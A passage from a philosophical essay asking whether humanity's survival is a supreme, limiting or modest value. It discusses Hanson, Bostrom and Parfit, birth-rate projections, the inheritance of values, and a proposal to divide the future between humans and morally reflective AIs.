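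However, the process that produced someone does not determine what that person should aim at. Suppose a couple had a son because they needed help on their farm, but he loves the violin and has no interest in farming. His love of the violin is not a mistake just because it does nothing for the harvest. His parents at least had a purpose in having him, whereas natural selection has no purposes and consists only in some things leaving more copies of themselves than others do.

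Aiming to win does not avoid arbitrary choices either. A childless teacher with a thousand devoted pupils is losing if we count genes but may be winning if we count culture. Hanson counts both, so he needs to say how many pupils are worth one child, which is the sort of line he says nobody has a principle for drawing.

### Winners nobody would want

A commenter on Hanson's post offers a counterexample with two possible futures. In one, your descendants have evolved into mouse-like rodents without intelligence. Aliens are fond of them, carry them around the galaxy and keep them from dying out for millions of years. In the other, your descendants are intelligent but far fewer, and the aliens confine them to Earth, where they also survive for millions of years. The rodents are far more successful by the standard of natural selection, but the commenter expects Hanson, like most people, to prefer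 the intelligent descendants.

In the example, we are to assume that the rodents are safe, which answers the objection Hanson could raise that pets are at the mercy of their owners. The rodents may also be happy, so someone who accepts the total view might prefer them if there were enough of them, but her reason would be their happiness rather than their success at reproducing.

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Nick Bostrom describes successful lineages that lack even happiness. In one of his scenarios, the fittest beings work all the time. People now enjoy games, dancing and conversation, perhaps because these once helped them show off their abilities to mates and allies. If such displays stopped being useful, beings that never played would outcompete those that did. In a darker scenario, uploaded minds hand over more and more of their mental work to standard specialised modules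 that do it better. Eventually, the economy may be immensely productive but contain no conscious beings.

Whether competition would eliminate consciousness is disputed. In *Tales from the Drift Wars*, Lantz paraphrases a conversation in which Hanson suggests that customers would pay at least 5% more for artificial cooks and chauffeurs that have experiences. The AI researcher Katja Grace replies that people might prefer them without. Hanson's suggestion also depends on customers who still care about such things, and there may be none in Bostrom's scenario. But even if Bostrom's scenarios are unlikely, they can still count against the idea that winning is what matters. If the unconscious economy would be worthless however long it lasted and however far it spread, reproductive success is not enough to make a future good.

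Bostrom thinks that avoiding such outcomes might require a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-maker at the highest level, which could be a democratic world government. Hanson agrees that stopping evolution would take a strong government over the whole of civilisation, but he thinks a stagnant civilisation might slowly decay, and he would not accept that risk. Vallinder also warns against fixing values too early, since we find some values of almost every past age horrifying and later people will probably think the same of ours. He discusses MacAskill's proposal to guide competition without ending it. Free speech would expose people to more ideas, migration would let them leave bad societies for better ones, and international rules would stop any one country from imposing its values on everyone else. The proposal assumes that we can already recognise some outcomes as better,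 so it does not settle what is ultimately valuable, but it does offer an alternative to both freezing values and leaving them entirely to selection.

### Where to stop

In the same conversation with Grace, Hanson asks how abstract our values are. Someone may not mind if a particular song disappears as long as people still like hip hop, or if hip hop disappears as long as there is music, or even if music disappears as long as people enjoy something else that is complex and takes skill. It bothers him that we have no principle for deciding where to stop. Grace answers that you have a reason to preserve whatever you do value. A commenter on *Which Of Your Origins Are You?* similarly sees no inconsistency in admitting that one's values are accidents of biology, time and place while still applying them to strange futures.

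This is a good reply to the charge of inconsistency, but it does not help a person who is unsure what she values. She could use a test based on reflective equilibrium, an idea Street discusses. She would adjust her particular judgments and her general principles until they fit together. Suppose she learns that evolution gave her both a suspicion of strangers and a love for her children. On reflection, she may decide to resist the suspicion and keep the love, although both have the same origin. This is a principled middle position, because she judges each value by whether it survives reflection, not by how she came to have it. Hanson can reply that people from different cultures will end up with different values. They probably will, but that is a problem only for someone who expects a single answer for everybody.

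The blogger Peter McCluskey takes another middle position, closer to Hanson's. He thinks most human values are means. We want wealth, prestige and safety largely because they give us power to get other things, and he doubts that our few ultimate ends differ much from those of simpler animals. He admits that the line between means and ends is unclear, since sex evolved as a means of spreading genes but people often treat it as an end. He also objects to treating AIs as either wholly our descendants or not our descendants at all. He cares about how much of his "genes", in a loose sense that includes culture, our successors will carry.

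Judging successors by degree can change which future to prefer. Suppose one policy gives a 90% chance of successors who keep 30% of what we value, and another gives a 20% chance of successors who keep 80%. If every bit counts equally, the first policy is better, because it preserves an expected 27% of what we value, against 16% for the second. If successors count only when they keep at least half, the first policy achieves nothing, so the second is better. McCluskey's approach suits values that come in separable parts, such as a stock of songs and proofs. It suits other values less well, since a successor with all our cleverness and none of our kindness might be worse than no successor.

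McCluskey notes that the more specific our demands on the distant future are, the less likely we are to get what we want. So where his preferences about descendants are only means, he tries to move them towards Hanson's, which are easier to satisfy. That is reasonable, just as a man who wants a garden only for the exercise and can't afford one can reasonably take up running. But the difficulty of satisfying an ultimate value is not a good reason to revise it, just as a woman whose friend is very hard to help does not improve matters by learning to care about someone else.

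## Which other values remain defensible

Most people who hope humanity will last also want to be happy, to decide for themselves whether to have children, to treat animals decently and to know the truth. If survival and growth are ultimate values, whether people can keep these other commitments depends on how they conflict with survival and growth.

### Contradiction, competition and dying out

Some values contradict the claim that survival matters for its own sake. A strict negative utilitarian, who counts only suffering, cannot consistently accept that claim. Other values compete with survival for money, land or time. For example, money spent on hospitals cannot also be spent on telescopes that search for dangerous asteroids. And people who hold certain values leave few successors. The Shakers, a Christian sect that required celibacy, had several thousand members in the nineteenth century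 and have a handful today.

Two values conflict logically only if one contradicts the other, not if they compete for resources or if holding one makes the other harder to achieve. A government that cannot afford both hospitals and telescopes can still value both. The Shakers' decline shows that celibacy is a poor way to keep a sect going, but doesn't settle whether a celibate life is holy. Whether a value contradicts survival also depends on how strong a claim is made for survival. An antinatalist must deny that survival outranks everything else, but can accept that it has some value.

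As Parfit explains, the fact that people lose out by acting on a value does not show that the value is mistaken. He calls a theory indirectly self-defeating if people who try to achieve the aims it gives them achieve those aims less well. In his example, a hedonist called Kate wants above all to write good books. She works so hard that she sometimes collapses with exhaustion, and she would be happier if she worked a little less. But she would work less only if she cared less about her books, and then her work would bore her. A person who never did anything against her own interests might therefore be less happy than Kate. This does not refute the theory that each of us should aim at our own happiness, because under that theory Kate should keep whatever motives make her happiest, including her love of writing.

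A theory is self-effacing if, by its own standards, everyone should believe a different theory. Suppose people would raise families only if they believed a comforting myth that nobody could believe while thinking that survival matters most. Anyone who did think so would have reason to spread the myth and forget why. Parfit argues that a self-effacing theory might still be the best one, since we cannot assume the truth is simple enough for the best theory to support belief in itself. *On Indirectly Self-defeating Moral Theories* (2008) resists this defence in the case of morality. A morality that people ought to forget would certainly be a strange guide to life, but that is an objection to its usefulness, and it could still be true.

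This reasoning defends both survival and the values that compete with it. Honesty would be no less good if liars left more descendants than honest people. Likewise, survival could still have final value even if people who had children purely for the sake of the species were such joyless parents that their own children wanted none.

Parfit is less tolerant of moral theories that are directly self-defeating, where people who successfully follow the theory achieve its aims less well than they otherwise would. Suppose two nations each care only about their own descendants, and each can build a weapon that protects it but makes a general catastrophe more likely. If neither builds the weapon, each has a 99% chance of surviving the century. If both build it, each has a 90% chance. If only one does, its own chance is 99.5% and the other's is 85%. Each nation improves its own chance by building, whatever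 the other does, so both build and end up at 90% instead of 99%.

Fullhart (2023), in *Embracing self-defeat in normative theory*, argues that self-defeat gives us no reason to reject a theory, because a self-defeating theory can still be consistent, guide action and serve as a standard for criticism. If he is right, the example does not refute partiality to one's own descendants. But both nations have reason to sign a treaty, and people who care equally about everyone's descendants would not build the weapons in the first place.

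### What each strength leaves room for

Survival can be one value among several, a limit on how people pursue their other values, or a supreme value that outranks the rest.

| | One value among several | A limit | Supreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual happiness | Can outweigh a small gain in safety | People may pursue it unless they endanger humanity | Matters only as a means or to break ties |
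| Reproductive freedom | Outweighs most reasons for compulsion | Complete, as long as enough people choose to have children | Ends when compulsion would make survival likelier |
| Equality | Is a goal alongside survival | Bears on who pays for keeping within the limit | Gives way to any gain in safety |
| Animals and wild nature | Can claim land that more people would use | Keep their claims unless human survival is at stake | Lose whatever land would make humanity safer |
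| Truth | Can be worth telling even if births fall | People may publish anything that does not endanger humanity | Gives way to any useful falsehood |

*What happens to five other values if humanity's survival is an ultimate value.*

People who accept the modest version can keep all of the five other values. Parfit mentions theories on which inequality, deception, coercion and betrayal are all bad in themselves, and someone can add the end of humanity to that list. Suppose a government could raise the birth rate slightly by telling people, falsely, that childless adults die ten years early. The lie would still be bad in itself, and a slight rise in births would hardly justify it. Growth conflicts with preserving wild nature more than survival does, because a steady population can leave a plain to the bison, but another billion people might need to farm it.

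If humanity's survival is only a limit on how we pursue other values, we don't have to do anything more for it once humanity is safe enough. A biologist, for example, may publish anything except results that would show a lone fanatic how to make a virus that kills everyone. If her laboratory has to close for safety, equality is a reason for everyone to share the loss instead of leaving it to her and her colleagues.

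Defenders of a limit have to say how much risk is too much. If they permit none, people can hardly do anything, and the limit is in practice the same as the supreme version. Suppose they permit a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction per century. At that rate, humanity would have about a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving a million years, or 10,000 centuries. They could require each century to be safer than the last, or they could accept that humanity will end eventually, which is consistent with thinking that other things matter too.

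Growth is a much stricter limit than survival. If no generation may be smaller than the one before it, people break the rule as soon as they have slightly too few children to replace themselves, even if humanity is in no danger.

### A state that guarantees survival

If survival outranks everything else, people must choose a world state that guarantees humanity's survival for a million years over a free world with a 99.9% chance of lasting as long. They must choose it even if the state assigns everyone a partner, orders women to bear children, monitors every laboratory and teaches an invented history so that nobody thinks of rebelling. The same would be true if the free world's chance were 99.9999%.

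Concern for future people does not explain this verdict. Suppose either world would contain 10 billion people at a time, each living eighty years, with an average welfare of 10 under the state and 80 in freedom. Over a million years, that makes 125 trillion lives. Total welfare would be 1,250 trillion units under the state and 10,000 trillion in freedom, if the free world lasts. Even if we count a free world that ends early as worth nothing, freedom is better on the total view as long as its chance of lasting exceeds 12.5%.

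Under the supreme version, the other values keep only two roles. They can be means to survival; for example, the state will make people happy if happy people cause less trouble. They can also break ties between options that make survival exactly equally likely, but such ties hardly ever occur. Someone who accepts this version can still believe that freedom and truth have final value, but she will almost never be able to act on that belief.

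A defender may reply that no tyranny could be so reliable, since officials who fear their rulers hide bad news. That is a good reason to distrust real tyrannies, but on this view freedom matters only because it makes people safer. A better reply, in the spirit of Allen Tough, is that the supreme value is a *flourishing* civilisation, and the state's subjects do not flourish. But freedom, happiness and truth then become parts of the supreme value, and the defender has to weigh them against a longer future, as people do on the modest version. If she refuses to weigh them, she must choose the state even if everyone in it is miserable.

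A limit is milder. Under it, people may choose freedom, because a 0.1% risk spread over a million years is far below what any reasonable limit would forbid. But if the free world were about to end because everyone in it had decided not to have children, a limit might permit, or perhaps require, some compulsion.

### Falling birth rates and the freedom not to have children

The UN's *World Population Prospects 2024* projects that the world's population will rise from 8.2 billion in 2024 to about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then fall to 10.2 billion by 2100. It puts the chance of a peak this century at 80%, up from about 30% a decade earlier. IISD's *Global Population to Peak This Century* reports that women now have 2.3 children on average, down from 3.3 in 1990, and that more than half of all countries are below 2.1, roughly the number needed to replace each generation.

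The decline may come sooner. The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick think global fertility is probably already below replacement, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026). They fitted a model to 236 countries and found downward trends in 219 of them, with none levelling off. They conjecture that modern life makes it harder to have a third child and easier to have none. They expect the population to peak in 2056, according to Aris's *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* (2026). It can keep growing until then because the large generations born when birth rates were higher are now having children (Economics Observatory, *How could falling birth rates reshape the global economy*).

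None of these forecasts implies a threat to humanity's existence this century. In *With a Whimper*, Geruso and Spears (2023) ask what would happen in the longer run if the whole world settled at birth rates already normal in some places. About 140 million babies were born in 2022.

| Children per woman | Example in 2023 | Births fall below 10 million a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | South America | 2660 |
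| 1.66 | United States | 2445 |
| 1.5 | Europe | 2345 |
| 1.2 | East Asia | 2280 |
| 1.0 | South Korea | 2270 |

*Geruso and Spears's projections if the whole world converged on each rate.*

At the American birth rate, fewer than 30 billion people would be born from now on, compared with 120 billion so far. Geruso and Spears do not expect the decline to continue down to the last couple, but they worry that a small population would be easier to wipe out. Deflecting an asteroid, for example, would cost the same however many people were alive, but a larger population could raise the money more easily. With equal incomes, a 0.1% tax on 10 billion people would raise twice as much as a 50% tax on 10 million.

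In their book *After the Spike* (2025), Spears and Geruso make three main claims, which Morris quotes in a review of the same name. They think that no future is more likely than one in which people have too few children to replace themselves, that a stable population would be better than a shrinking one, and that nobody yet knows how to achieve it. They base the forecast partly on 27 countries where women's lifetime average fell below 1.9 children and has never risen back above two. They also cite two statisticians' estimate of a 90% chance that fertility will stay below replacement until at least 2300.

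Karpf, in *Defusing the Depopulation Bomb*, calls this futurism dressed up as social science, because nobody has been good at predicting how people will behave a century ahead. He imagines the year 2175, with 4.1 billion people living among buildings made for 10 billion, and suggests that the spare room might lead them to have slightly larger families. He adds that low birth rates today do not stop later generations from having more children, whereas every tonne of carbon emitted makes climate change harder to deal with.

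Some arithmetic supports him on this. If replacement takes 2.05 children per woman, five generations at 1.66 would shrink the size of a generation to about 35% of the original, and five more at 2.5 would bring it back to about 94%. Survival therefore gives no reason for emergency measures now. Spears and Geruso can reply that nobody has seen a lasting recovery of that kind, and that people who grow used to small families may not want larger ones. On the total view, a recovery would also come too late for the good lives that people could have lived in the meantime.

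Karpf thinks the strongest objection to campaigns for more births is that other people's reproductive choices are none of our business. Spears and Geruso also oppose compulsion. According to their publisher, Penguin, they believe the population can stabilise only through women's reproductive rights and individual choice. They also think compulsion ruins lives without changing birth rates much. China's birth rate had already dropped to nearly two and a half children per woman when it adopted the one-child policy in 1980. *Review (#2/2) of After the Spike* cites the book's example of how restrictions can backfire, in which limits on reproductive healthcare, as in Texas, can deter couples at high risk of miscarriage from trying for a child.

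If compulsion does not work, even someone who thinks survival is supreme has no reason to support it, but this makes reproductive freedom depend on an empirical finding. If fining childless adults reliably raised the birth rate to 2.1 children per woman, anyone who had opposed compulsion only because it failed would have to support the fines. Someone who values freedom for its own sake could still oppose them, and on the modest version she would probably be right, because humanity could shrink for centuries before it was in danger.

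People can support parents without compelling anyone. Karpf favours generous parental leave, affordable housing and universal pre-school, and thinks they would be worth having even if the population were growing. Geruso and Spears stress that women do most of the work of producing the next generation while too many men leave them to it. Sharing that work more fairly serves equality whether or not it raises the birth rate. Geruso and Spears admit that nobody has shown that such policies can return birth rates to replacement level. Sweden spends about twice the share of its income on family benefits that the United States does, yet both countries had 1.70 children per woman in 2019.

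Truth is at risk in this debate too. Weil (2024), in *Replacement Fertility is Neither Natural nor Optimal nor Likely*, notes that Russia passed a law against "child-free propaganda" in 2024. Such a law stops people from making a case that others might find convincing. Karpf fears that even a liberal argument for more births will help politicians who want to control women. Geruso and Spears, who heard the same warning from a colleague, take it seriously but think that ignoring the figures would not help. That seems right, since anyone who values both truth and freedom can report the decline and also say what governments may not do about it.

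Over several centuries, a smaller human population could leave far more land to other species, though whether that benefits the animals depends on how good their lives are. Geruso and Spears argue that population decline will come too late to help with climate change, because governments need to cut emissions within decades, when the population will still be growing. Karpf replies that they assume governments will meet their targets.

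### How far values can be passed on

Parents who want humanity to last usually also want their descendants to share some of their values. The evidence suggests parents have only limited influence over this. Geruso and Spears report that people from large families tend to have somewhat larger families, but that the correlation is too small to make much difference to the population. They cite one simulation in which a group with consistently very high fertility would need about seven centuries to have a major effect worldwide.

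Religion shows a similar pattern. The economist Bryan Caplan cites a study of more than 7,000 adult Australian twins in which identical twins were no more likely than fraternal twins to share a religion, so upbringing seems to affect which religion people have, and genes do not. But twin and adoption studies find that parents have surprisingly little influence on how devout their children become, so a father may raise children who identify as Catholic but never go to Mass.

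Some attitudes seem to last much longer than a generation. The economists Nathan Nunn and Leonard Wantchekon found that Africans whose ancestors came from the areas that suffered most from the slave trade are less trusting today. The result is no longer statistically significant without the respondents from Benin, Ghana and Nigeria, though they make up about a quarter of the sample. Studies of this kind tend to find small effects, but they compare populations, so they miss whatever all of them have inherited. If early Christians influenced all of Europe equally, comparing Italian cities would not reveal their influence.

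Institutions may preserve values better than parents do, but they can also let values survive in name only. A commenter on Overcoming Bias, Robin Hanson's blog, wonders how a culture could keep a value such as free inquiry while adapting in every other way. When free inquiry became a burden, people would be tempted to define it more narrowly, postpone the audits that would expose violations, or deny that it had ever been sacred. The commenter fears that we may have to choose between adapting completely and not changing at all. That seems too pessimistic, since courts have kept the right to a fair trial for centuries while changing their procedures, though they have often upheld it poorly.

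### Leaving successors free to change their minds

Even if we could lock in our successors' values, we might lock in our own mistakes. Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, points out that nearly every past society accepted oppression, needless wars or torture, and that it would be suspicious if ours were the first without serious errors. The blogger suggests that our errors may include indifference to the suffering of wild animals, and that we may also come to ignore the interests of digital minds.

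Bentham's Bulldog concludes that we should eventually let artificial minds make most high-stakes decisions, once people have good evidence that they are trustworthy, skilled at moral reasoning and willing to revise their values. Part of the argument is that our own values could stay the same for millions of years only if somebody fixed them, which would be as bad as if the ancient Egyptians had fixed theirs for everyone. If our values change instead, they will end up alien to us anyway, and it is better for them to change through careful reflection than through competition.

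The dilemma leaves out much of what parents and teachers do. A mother can raise her daughter to be honest, explain why honesty matters and teach her to argue, knowing that her daughter may use those skills against her. This passes on the value without making it permanent, and makes the daughter less likely to give it up for a bad reason. The dilemma also doesn't show that machines should do the reflecting. People could use machines as advisers and still make the decisions themselves, though Bentham's Bulldog expects that most people would ignore advice they disliked.

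The freedom to revise values includes the freedom to revise the value of survival. Suppose that in 2300 our descendants study the question for a century and conclude that humanity should peacefully come to an end. If survival is supreme, we ought to prevent this now by making them unable to reach that conclusion. If it is a limit, we might try to make that one value permanent and leave them free to revise the rest. On the modest version, we can give them our reasons for going on and accept that they may find better reasons to stop. Anyone who thinks she might be wrong about survival has reason to prefer the modest version, but also to make sure that our descendants do not decide in a hurry, since nobody would be left to correct a mistake.

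### Dividing the future

People who want a recognisably human future and people who want whatever is impersonally best might both get most of what they want. Bentham's Bulldog suggests that humans could keep full control of the solar system and a large share of other resources, while morally reflective AIs used the rest of the universe for whatever they found to be most valuable. Most people would lose little under this division, because they care far more about what happens near Earth than about galaxies that nobody will reach for millions of years.

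The proposal suits people who want to preserve humanity better than those who want it to grow. Preserving a language, a way of life or the species takes very little of the universe. Someone who wants human civilisation to fill the universe would have to give up nearly everything she hoped for, and Bentham's Bulldog has to assume that such people are few.

The division also works only for values that are tied to a place. Suppose that AIs who accept the total view fill a distant region with a trillion minds at welfare 2. By their standards, this adds 2 trillion units of value. For someone who sets the critical level at 10, it subtracts 8 trillion, which is more than ten times what 10 billion people at welfare 80 would add near Earth. She cannot ignore the loss just because it is far away. If the same resources could instead support 80 billion minds at welfare 20, the AIs would count only 1.6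 trillion units, but she would count a gain of 800 billion. Bentham's Bulldog recommends this sort of compromise if there are no moral facts to discover. If there are, the AIs are to follow them, and she may get no compromise.

Full control of the solar system would also let humans go on farming animals cruelly or mistreating created minds there. Those beings have the same moral claims on us wherever they live, so the agreement would have to limit what humans may do there as well as what AIs may do elsewhere.

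The agreement would also have to last. If nobody could ever revise it, our successors would be bound by terms we chose with our present knowledge, but if either side could, humans would have to rely on the goodwill of minds that controlled almost everything else.
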